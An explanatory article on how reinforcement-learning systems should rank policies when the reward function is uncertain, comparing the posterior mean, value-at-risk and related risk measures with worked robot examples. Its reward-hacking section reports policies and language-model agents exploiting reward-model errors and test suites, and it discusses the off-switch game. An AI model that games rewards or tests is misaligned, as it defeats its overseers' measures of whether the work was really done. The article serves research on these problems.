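# Which risk measure should govern policy choice when the reward is uncertain

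## Choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. In textbook problems, a person specifies the reward, such as the points scored in a game or the negative of the time a robot takes to reach a door. For much of what people want from AI systems, nobody can specify the reward accurately, so developers have the system infer one from what people do and what they say they prefer. That evidence is seldom enough to identify a single reward function, so the system is left with many candidates, some more probable than others. A course of action that looks excellent under one candidate may look terrible under another.

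A system that is uncertain about the reward function needs a rule that turns each option's spread of possible values into one number, so that it can rank the options. Such a rule is called a risk measure. It can be the average over all candidate reward functions, the value that the option reaches with 95% probability, or the average over only the worst candidates. It can also weight bad values exponentially more than good ones, or use only the value under the single worst candidate. Two systems with the same beliefs may choose opposite actions if they use different risk measures.

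### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The reward function r assigns a reward to each pair of state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

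Rewards arrive over time, and the convention is to discount later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps off counts for about 35% of one received now. The expected return of a policy π under a reward function r is the average, over all the ways events might unfold, of the discounted sum:

v(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

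Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives a second way of writing this. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can treat each step separately. At step t the expected reward is a sum over all pairs (s, a): the probability of being at that pair, times its reward. Now collect the terms by pair instead of by step. Each reward r(s, a) ends up multiplied by

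u(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

which is the discounted amount of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. This is the policy's occupancy measure, and the expected return is simply the sum, over all pairs, of u(s, a) × r(s, a).

In an example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes, a system is in a neutral state at every even step and in either a good or a bad state at every odd step. If its policy reaches the good state with probability q at each odd step, the occupancy of the good state is qγ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74q when γ = 0.9. If the reward is w in the good state and zero elsewhere, the return is about 4.74qw. When the designer revises w, the return changes in proportion, so the designer can recalculate it without running the policy again.

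The environment and the policy determine the occupancies, the reward function determines the reward per visit, and the return is linear in each. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) build their method on this linearity in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They write every candidate reward as a vector, so a policy's returns under a thousand candidates are a thousand dot products with the same occupancy vector. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features (time on the road, collisions, items delivered), the return depends on the policy only through one expected discounted count per feature.

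Linearity also makes it easier to search for a good policy. The return is hard to optimize as a function of the action probabilities because it contains products of probabilities chosen in different states. The achievable occupancies, by contrast, form a convex polytope, whose constraints require the discounted time spent in each state to equal the discounted time that flows into it. We can recover a policy from any point in the polytope by dividing each action's occupancy in a state by the total for that state. If no new evidence about the reward arrives along the way, policies with memory offer no advantage, because each has the same occupancies as some policy that depends only on the current state, and hence the same return under every candidate reward.

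### Where a distribution over rewards comes from

A reward hypothesis is one reward function that might be the true one. The reward posterior is the probability distribution over these hypotheses given the evidence. In robotics the evidence is often a set of demonstrations. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts from a prior over reward functions and raises the probability of those that would make the demonstrator's behaviour likely. Preference comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two trajectories, support the same kind of update. So does a proxy reward written by a designer, which inverse reward design treats as fallible evidence of what the designer wanted. The posterior usually has no simple formula, so a sampling algorithm approximates it with a list of, say, a few thousand equally weighted reward functions.

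The posterior stays wide because, as Brown and colleagues note, infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) give two small examples in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. In one, a simulated robot should pick up litter inside a white area and keep out of the grey border, and it receives three pairwise preferences. In all the evidence, the preferred behaviour coincides with being in the white area, but that is not why it is preferred, so many different weightings of "white", "grey" and "litter" explain the preferences. In the other, a robot arm learns from five comparisons to reach a target. None of the demonstrations enters a marked region. Every sampled hypothesis gives the target a strongly positive weight, but the region's weight ranges from −1 to +1, the full span available.

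The same problem arises when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for moving its outputs away from those of a reference policy. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, with no measure of how uncertain that score is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose treating the score as a random variable. Its distribution can come from a Bayesian last layer, which yields a normal distribution for each answer, or from an ensemble of reward models trained on the same task, whose disagreement is used in place of a posterior. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, describes what they try to estimate as the uncertainty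 that comes from limited preference data.

An ensemble only coarsely approximates the distribution over reward functions. Hahami and colleagues give three to ten members as the typical size. With five equally weighted members, each carries 20% of the probability, so the worst 5% of the distribution is just the member with the lowest reward estimate.

Whatever its source, the posterior over reward functions gives each policy π a return distribution, which is the distribution of its expected return v(π, r) when r is drawn from the posterior. A risk measure has to score this distribution.

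### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the environment

Most of the large literature on risk in reinforcement learning is about something other than uncertainty over the reward function. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses a pair of experiments to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first experiment runs the same policy many times on a single, fully known decision problem. The return varies from run to run because the environment is random. The second draws many decision problems from the posterior, runs the policy many times on each, and records only the average return for each problem. These averages also vary, and more runs would not remove that variation, because it reflects ignorance about which problem is the real one. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the two kinds internal and parametric uncertainty; other writers call them aleatoric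 and epistemic.

Random outcomes and uncertainty about the reward function can have very different effects. Suppose a robot's task is worth 100 or 0 depending on the toss of a fair coin, and everybody agrees on those values. There is only one reward function, and the expected return under it is 50. The return distribution, in the sense used here, is therefore a single point, and the task scores 50 under all the rules listed at the outset. Now suppose the task is either always worth 100 or always worth 0, and the robot does not know which. Over a thousand repetitions, the first robot will almost certainly earn about 50,000, while the second will earn either 100,000 or nothing.

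The calculation first averages over chance under each reward hypothesis, then applies the risk measure to the variation that remains across hypotheses. Risk-sensitive methods in the more common sense skip the posterior and apply the measure to run-to-run variation under one fixed reward. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026), for example, uses a deterministic reward function and treats the transition probabilities as the unknowns. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another such method, for training on mathematical reasoning. A checker returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method sums the scores over bundles of questions, and training concentrates on the low end of the resulting distribution. This directs effort towards hard questions but doesn't protect against a faulty checker, because the checker's scores define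 the distribution.

Related work applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the transition probabilities instead of the reward. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the transition probabilities as random and the rewards as known. The objective looks nearly identical to the one for uncertain rewards, but the computation is much harder. The transition probabilities appear in the accounting constraints on the occupancy measure, so each hypothesis about them has its own polytope, whereas all hypotheses about the reward share one. Results about "uncertain Markov decision processes" with one kind of uncertainty therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

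Uncertainty about the reward is easier to separate from uncertainty about transitions in language models than in robotics. Hahami and colleagues point out that when a model writes text, the next state is the old text plus the new word, so the transitions hold no uncertainty. Only the quality of the finished answer remains uncertain.

### Why optimisation finds the errors in a reward estimate

Errors in a reward estimate do not cancel out when a policy is chosen to maximise it, because maximisation favours policies whose reward is overestimated. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the learned or written reward by exploiting its errors, without doing what was wanted. The system need not intend this.

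Suppose a reward model scores each candidate answer at its true worth plus an error, and the errors average zero. The top-ranked answer's score still tends to be too high, because answers with favourable errors are more likely to rank first. If ten answers are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the top score exceeds the answer's true worth by about 1.5 on average. With a thousand answers, the excess is about 3.2. Stronger optimisation amounts to searching more candidates, so it increases the overstatement.

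Real errors are also larger for some outputs than for others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how training usually goes. At first, higher scores go with better answers, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. The score for these outputs depends on surface features, such as length or an authoritative tone, that happened to accompany quality in that data. A sound proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score, and the fabricated one is easier to produce. Hahami and colleagues cite, as the standard sign of this, experiments in which the score on the trained reward model keeps rising but diverges from the score on a stronger reference model.

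This is why a posterior over reward functions is useful. If the hypotheses disagree most where data were scarce, their disagreement identifies the region that optimisation drifts into, and a system can lower its reward estimate there. This is called pessimism, and a cautious risk measure is one way to implement it. It depends on the hypotheses disagreeing where the errors are, so it can't correct for a mistake that they all share.

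Not every case called reward hacking involves a learned reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language-model agents that can run code and edit files, and compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning. The exploitation rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family and does not infer a general trend. That caution seems right, though the selection argument does predict a higher rate for R1-Zero. When an agent exploits a test suite or a scoring script, a reward posterior helps only if it includes hypotheses under which a passed test may be worth nothing.

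### Risk measures and their axioms

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define a risk metric as a mapping from a random cost to a real number. They imagine a certification agency that asks a robot's owner for a deposit to cover costs the robot might incur, and they propose properties that any sensible deposit should have. Most of these properties come from finance. Some of the inequalities reverse when the metric is applied to returns, where higher is better, instead of costs.

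In the table, ρ is a risk measure, and X and Y are the returns of two policies, each taking one value per reward hypothesis.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X is at least Y under every hypothesis, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). |
| Translation invariance | A sure gain of c raises the score by c: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. |
| Positive homogeneity | Rescaling the returns by β ≥ 0 rescales the score: ρ(βX) = βρ(X). |
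| Subadditivity | Combining returns adds no risk; with higher as better, ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). |
| Concavity | A blend scores at least the blend of the scores: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), for λ between 0 and 1. |
| Comonotone additivity | If X and Y rise and fall together across the hypotheses, ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y). |
| Law invariance | If X and Y have the same probability distribution, ρ(X) = ρ(Y). |
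| Time consistency | If two plans earn the same up to the next step, and one scores at least as well in every situation possible there, it scores at least as well now. |

A measure that satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity is a coherent risk measure. Every coherent measure is also concave, because subadditivity splits a weighted average of two returns into two terms and positive homogeneity lets the weights λ and 1 − λ be factored out. A measure can be concave without being coherent, however. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. Because the return is linear, the robot's return under each hypothesis is the average of the two policies' returns. Concavity requires that the robot score no worse than the average of the two policies' scores.

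Plausible formulas can violate even monotonicity, the mildest of these conditions. Majumdar and Pavone consider a robot that minimises the mean cost plus the variance. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same four circumstances. The first is never worse than the second and is better in one circumstance. But its costs are more spread out, so it scores 3.75 against 3.44 for the second, and the robot picks the second.

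### A robot at the edge of uncertain ground

The main rules can disagree even on one small decision. Javed and colleagues simulate a robot that must reach a goal and can either cross or go around patches of ground whose value is uncertain. They suggest thinking of the patches as grass, which is probably easy to drive over but may hide mud or holes.

| Probability of the hypothesis | Return from crossing | Return from the detour |
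|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −500 | −10 |
| 0.05 | −40 | −10 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.30 | 40 | −10 |
| 0.40 | 50 | −10 |

The probabilities and the values for crossing come from Javed and colleagues. Their printed formula subtracts the value of the ground, which would make −500 a large bonus. But they describe crossing as favourable on average, with some probability of being highly unfavourable, so the numbers in the table are payoffs. The fixed penalty of 10 for the detour is added here; in the original task, the penalty for going round depends on the path.

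All the spread in the crossing column comes from uncertainty about the reward. If the true reward is −500, the robot gets −500 every time it crosses. The detour column has no spread, so it scores −10 under every rule. A robot that chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin gets the midpoint of the two values in each row, from −255 in the top row to 20 in the bottom row.

There is a 90% probability that crossing does no harm, but the remaining 10% includes a loss fifty times as large as that of taking the detour. Whether crossing is worth the risk depends on the risk measure. Javed and colleagues simulated a robot whose objective was a weighted mix of the average return over all hypotheses and the average over the worst ones. The robot drove straight through the uncertain ground when most of the weight was on the overall average. As the weight shifted to the worst hypotheses, its path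 curved outwards until it took the long way round and hardly touched the uncertain ground.

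## The case for the posterior mean

The simplest risk measure is the mean, which ranks policies by their average return over the reward posterior. For the robot at the edge of the uncertain ground, crossing has five possible returns. Multiplied by their probabilities, they add up to −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5. The detour scores −10, so a robot that uses the mean crosses, even though it assigns a 5% probability to a loss of 500.

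There is a serious argument that a system with a sound posterior should choose the policy with the highest posterior mean reward, and that any extra caution is a mistake. Choosing this way does look reckless.

### Why caution might belong inside the reward

The argument comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved its central theorem in 1947. The theorem applies to an agent that chooses between lotteries with known probabilities and whose preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), if it prefers A to B and B to C then it prefers A to C (transitivity), a small enough change in the probabilities does not overturn a strict preference (continuity),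 and a component that two lotteries share does not affect which one it prefers (independence). Such an agent acts as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and maximised the expected value of that number.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that does not assume known probabilities, in which the agent's preferences also determine its degrees of belief. Savage's version fits this problem better because the true reward function is not drawn from a known distribution, and the posterior represents only the system's beliefs about it.

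Both theorems allow caution, but only in the utilities. Suppose a person prefers a sure £50 to a coin toss for £100 or nothing. A utility equal to the square root of the money explains this preference, because the sure sum then has a utility of 7.1 and the toss averages 5. A rule that also gave extra weight to losing the toss would count the same aversion twice. Likewise, if getting stuck in mud is worse for the robot's owner than −500 suggests, the designer should lower the number, and the robot should still maximise the mean.

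Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a car, on average, does not crash. A defender of the mean can answer that the car averages utilities, not behaviour. If a crash counts as −1,000,000 and a minute's delay as −1, the car will accept the delay whenever that removes more than a one-in-a-million chance of crashing. Majumdar and Pavone also complain that adjusting the costs until a robot behaves well soon becomes "cost function hacking". This is a real practical difficulty, but their costs are sums of money, and expected utility theory does not require maximising expected money.

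It is less clear that a learned reward is a utility in the theorems' sense. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the demonstrator tries to maximise total expected reward in an environment that may be random. A reward inferred on that assumption already reflects the demonstrator's attitude to gambles, at least if the demonstrations included some. People who compare two finished answers from a language model face no gamble, so their choices can't show how much risk they would accept. This weakens the case for simply averaging the scores of a reward model trained on such choices.

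### The independence axiom

Tail-based rules violate the independence condition. Independence requires that if an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, then for any third lottery C and any probability p above zero, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C". When the reward is uncertain, C stands for the hypotheses under which two policies earn the same.

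Suppose a cleaning robot scores each policy by its average return over the worst 5% of the posterior. It finds a pile of old magazines, which it can leave or recycle.

| Reward hypothesis | Probability, case 1 | Probability, case 2 | Return from leaving | Return from recycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner cares only about the floor | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| The owner wants the clutter gone | 0.95 | 0.475 | 40 | 100 |
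| The owner collects the magazines | 0.05 | 0.025 | 40 | 0 |

In case 1, leaving the pile alone scores 40 and recycling scores 0, so the robot leaves it alone. In case 2, half of the worst 5% of outcomes for recycling are zeros and half are hundreds, so recycling scores 50. Leaving still scores 40, so the robot recycles. The robot's choice changes even though case 2 differs only by adding a 50% probability of a hypothesis under which the choice doesn't matter. The mean favours recycling in both cases, by 95 to 40 in case 1 and by 97.5 to 70 in case 2.

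The reversal can make the robot avoid information. Suppose that in case 2 it can ask, with no loss of return, whether the owner cares only about the floor. If the answer is yes, it will earn 100 whatever it does. If the answer is no, it is back in case 1, so it will leave the magazines and earn 40. Asking therefore scores 40 on the worst 5% of outcomes, whereas recycling without asking scores 50. The robot would give up almost 10 units of return to avoid hearing the answer. It could avoid this problem by committing in advance to recycle, but after a "no" it would have to act against its ranking.

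*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out a theorem by I. J. Good about agents that maximise expected utility. If learning is free and such an agent is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, it never expects to do worse by learning before it chooses. Agents that pay special attention to worst cases have no such guarantee because, as Neth explains, they give extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead them.

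### Buchak's risk-weighted alternative

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires independence. One of their main examples is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In its usual form, people first choose between a guaranteed good prize and a lottery with an 89% chance of the same prize, a 10% chance of a better one and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the guaranteed prize. They then choose between an 11% chance of the good prize and a 10% chance of the better one, and many take the chance of the better one. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that is the same for both options within each choice, so independence requires people to choose the same way each time.

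The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* notes that no assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. One can call the preferences irrational, redescribe the prizes (for example, by counting missing out on a guaranteed prize as an extra harm) or reject expected utility theory.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, rejects the theory. In her alternative, the agent lists the possible utilities from worst to best, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. It is certain of at least x₁, and it gets each further step up with some probability. A risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, determines how much each of those probabilities counts:

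REU = x₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ r(P(utility ≥ xᵢ)) · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, risk-weighted utility is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely gains count for less. Buchak's example is a choice between a stable job worth 4 and a start-up that might be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 but a risk-weighted utility of only 3.10 under r(p) = p², so the cautious agent keeps the job. With the same function, crossing the uncertain ground scores −31.25, so the robot takes the detour. The average over the worst 5% also has this form, with r(p) staying at zero until p reaches 0.95 and then rising in a straight line to 1.

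Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities don't settle how far the chance of doing well in some states should make up for doing badly in others. Agents must decide this before they can pursue their ends, even if they choose the mean. Her axioms are strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory, so the dispute is over whether rationality requires the stronger ones.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, finds some support for Buchak's theory in a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. The theorem implies that if the curvature of utility alone explained why people refuse small, slightly favourable bets, they would also have to refuse absurdly generous large ones. But *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) objects that Buchak's theory violates betweenness, the requirement that someone indifferent between two options also be indifferent to randomising between them.

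Buchak's defence applies to individuals pursuing their own ends. A robot acting for someone else would need to know that person's risk function as well as their reward function, and the evidence it learns from may contain little information about the risk function. This does not justify using the mean, which also makes an assumption about the person, namely that r(p) = p.

### One averaged reward function

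The mean is also the easiest measure to compute. A policy's occupancies u(s, a) do not depend on the reward, so they come outside the average over the posterior:

E[v(π, r)] = Σ u(s, a) · E[r(s, a)] = v(π, r̄)

The reward function r̄ gives each state-action pair its posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for r̄ minimises the expected loss in value relative to the policy that would be best under the true reward. An ordinary planner can therefore find this policy using r̄ as its only reward function.

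The drawback is that the planner does not hedge, because r̄ carries no information about the uncertainty. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that makes office supplies for a person without knowing how much that person values paperclips relative to staples. It can make fifty of each or ninety of one kind. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to staples being worth 1 each and paperclips nothing, and a 40% probability to the reverse. Ninety staples are then worth 54 on average, while fifty of each are worth 50 in either case. The robot makes ninety staples, accepting a 40% probability of producing nothing useful for an expected gain of 4. It would do the same if it knew for certain that a staple was worth 0.6 and a paperclip 0.4.

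*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does not use the mean because it would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a map without lava, and the robot later meets lava. The designer's reward carries no information about lava, so if the prior for lava's value is centred on zero, the posterior mean is about zero too. A robot that maximises the mean therefore treats lava as neutral ground, whether the plausible values run from −1 to +1 or from −1,000 to +1,000.

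Uncertainty matters again if the robot can still learn. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues from this that a robot unsure of its plan's value has reason to keep its off switch working, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about the plan. Neth illustrates this with an assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she has a 60% probability of approving, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

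The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant grows more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth warns that a robot may misread the answer. With these numbers, an assistant that mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, one time in eighty does better on average by not asking.

### The optimiser's curse

So far the argument has assumed that the posterior is correct. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the selection effect behind reward hacking, in which the top-ranked option tends to look better than it is. They put the average overstatement at 1.54 for ten options that are all worth 0 and whose value estimates have independent standard normal errors.

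*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in true value. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler first reported an overstatement of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007). Positively correlated errors also reduce the overstatement, since an error that raises every estimate equally gives no option an advantage.

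Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines a prior for the true values with each estimate, weighted by the estimate's reliability, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. If the true values vary around 0 with standard deviation τ and the errors have standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). For ten options known to be equally good, τ is 0, so the highest estimate's average of 1.54 shrinks to 0. If τ and σ are both 1, the highest of ten estimates averages 2.18, but its posterior mean averages 1.09, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

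Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean adds no bias, however many options the optimiser searches. A correct posterior mean is the average true value given the evidence, and the choice depends only on that evidence. A system with a correct reward posterior can therefore maximise the mean without limit, and the true reward will not, on average, fall short of the estimate.

Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions in this remedy come from. One answer is to estimate the spread of true values from the options themselves, as hierarchical Bayesian methods do. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a coauthor of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers used such methods. But these methods still need a sound model of the errors, and a wrong one can change which option ranks first.

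Suppose the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have standard deviation 1 for familiar options but 3 for unfamiliar ones. The correct posterior mean is 1 for a familiar option with an estimate of 2, and 0.4 for an unfamiliar option with an estimate of 4. A system that assumes errors of 1 everywhere rates the unfamiliar option at 2 and picks it. Searching more widely makes the mistake worse. On average, this system rates the best-looking of ten unfamiliar options at 2.4, when its true value is 0.5. With a thousand such options, the figures are 5.1 and 1.0.

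The mean therefore fails when the posterior overestimates reward mainly for policies that the optimiser can find. Reward models often overestimate the reward of outputs that were rare in their training data. In the crossing example, a small error is enough to change the decision. If the probability of the −500 hypothesis is 8% instead of 5%, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the mean return from crossing falls from +5 to −10.9, and the detour becomes the better choice. A robot that can choose among a hundred such patches of ground will tend to cross one whose danger it has underestimated.

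## The case for value-at-risk: a guarantee at a stated confidence

Crossing the uncertain ground has a mean return of +5, but no hypothesis gives a return of 5, and the figure doesn't tell the robot's owner how likely a bad result is. Value-at-risk (VaR) does. It is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds under all but a stated share of the posterior:

VaR_ε(π) = the largest y for which P( v(π, r) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

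Crossing returns at least 0 with 90% probability, so its VaR at tail level ε = 10% is 0. It returns at least −40 with 95% probability, so its VaR at ε = 5% is −40. The detour's VaR is −10 at every tail level. A robot that ranks policies by VaR therefore crosses if ε is 10% and takes the detour if ε is 5%.

In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) studied how to find the policy with the highest VaR, a problem they called the percentile criterion. The planner chooses a policy π and a number y together, making y as large as possible while v(π, r) ≥ y holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

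Definitions of VaR differ slightly. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) uses the lowest value whose cumulative probability reaches the tail level. Under that definition, crossing scores −40 at the 10% tail level and −500 at the 5% level, so the robot takes the detour in both cases. The definitions disagree only when the tail level falls exactly on a jump in the distribution, but this happens easily with a small reward-model ensemble. With five equally weighted members and a tail level of 20%, one definition gives the lowest estimate and the other gives the second lowest.

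### A guarantee that people can read

VaR is attractive mainly because its score is easy to interpret. An owner, an insurer or a regulator can use the statement "at least −40 with 95% probability" without knowing how the robot plans. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, attribute VaR's wide use in finance partly to this ease of interpretation. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes 5% as a common tail level, small enough to give a meaningful guarantee without making the policy overly cautious.

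The 95% is a degree of belief about the reward, not the share of runs that go well. If the posterior is correct, the guarantee holds no matter how many policies the planner searched, for the same reason that the posterior mean stays unbiased.

VaR also requires little knowledge of the extreme tail. The owner may know that grass sometimes hides deep mud without knowing whether getting stuck is worth −500 or −5,000. If it is −5,000 rather than −500, the mean return of crossing falls from +5 to −220, but VaR at the worst 5% stays at −40. The owner needs to know only that getting stuck is worse than −40 and has a probability of 5%. For the same reason, one absurd value among a thousand sampled hypotheses can shift the mean a lot but hardly affects VaR.

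Ignoring the tail is reasonable when the requirement is pass-or-fail. If a customer will reject any delivery that scores below 80, a score of 10 is no worse than a score of 79. A policy's VaR at the worst 5% is at least c exactly when the policy has at least a 95% probability of returning c or more. Engineers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint, and Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision.

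### Bounds for a policy learned from demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied VaR directly to a reward posterior. Their motivating example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations to help patients out of bed. Before the robot starts work, the staff want a bound on how much worse its policy might be than the best one. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

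The method measures a policy's loss under each reward hypothesis, which is the return of the best policy for that hypothesis minus the return of the policy under test. (Measuring against the best policy, or against any other baseline, can change which policy ranks first.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, scaling each so that the absolute values of its feature weights add up to 1. Without this step, doubling the weights would double the loss while leaving the best policy unchanged.
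2. Compute the policy's loss under each sampled reward function.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Read off the loss at the chosen percentile, moving a few places up the list to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 samples sorted from smallest loss to largest and a tail level of 5%, the simple estimate is the 950th loss. Brown and Niekum's formula takes the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence that the estimate is not below the true percentile. The formula assumes independent samples, but their sampling algorithm produces correlated ones, so the actual confidence may be below 95%.

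The bounds were tested on 200 random grid worlds in which the system had to infer the value of eight kinds of terrain. The bound at the worst 5% averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and the true loss was within the bound in 98% of trials. An older bound, which does not use the posterior, gave 143, 64 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations. No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, so those values are uninformative. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

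A driving simulation tested whether the bound could rank policies. The system saw one demonstration of 100 steps in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. It then assessed three policies, with these average results over 20 repetitions:

| Policy | Collisions | Loss bound from VaR at the worst 5% | Worst-case loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
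| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound puts the safe driver last because it assumes the true reward depends entirely on whichever feature differs most between the policy and the demonstration. The safe driver differs most from the demonstration in its preference for the right lane. The posterior gives little weight to a reward that depends only on lanes, since the demonstrator used all of them.

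But the guarantee is only as reliable as the posterior. In the grid worlds, the true weights came from roughly the same distribution as the system's prior. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time but configured the system for a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bounds often fell below the true loss. Assuming a less reliable demonstrator restored the bounds' accuracy.

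Later work used the bounds to direct learning. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a robot request the demonstrations that should most reduce the VaR of its loss, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses VaR bounds to decide when a robot has received enough demonstrations.

### Why finding the best policy is hard

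Evaluating a given policy, as Brown and Niekum's procedure does, is easy, but finding the policy with the highest VaR is much harder. Suppose the posterior consists of 100 equally weighted reward functions and the tail level is 5%. The planner may ignore any five of them. Once it has chosen the five, it can use linear programming to find the policy with the best minimum return over the other 95, because returns are linear in the occupancies. But there are about 75 million ways to choose the five. With 1,000 reward functions and 50 to ignore, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the 50.

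Chen and Bowling (2012) report in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* that Delage and Mannor proved that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard for general uncertainty about rewards or transitions, even over a short fixed horizon. No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem has a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Chen and Bowling show that this difficulty goes away for measures that never give a worse percentile less weight than a better one. VaR doesn't meet this condition because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on those below. It also isn't concave, so a blend of two policies can score below both.

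Approximate methods are still available. Brown and Niekum started from an ordinary learned policy and changed one action at a time, each time choosing the change that most reduced the VaR of the policy's loss at the worst 1%. Their test world had white and red cells, and the demonstration showed that red was worse but not by how much. The ordinary policy treated red as slightly worse and crossed some of it, while the improved policy avoided it. This search stops when no single change helps, so it may miss the best policy.

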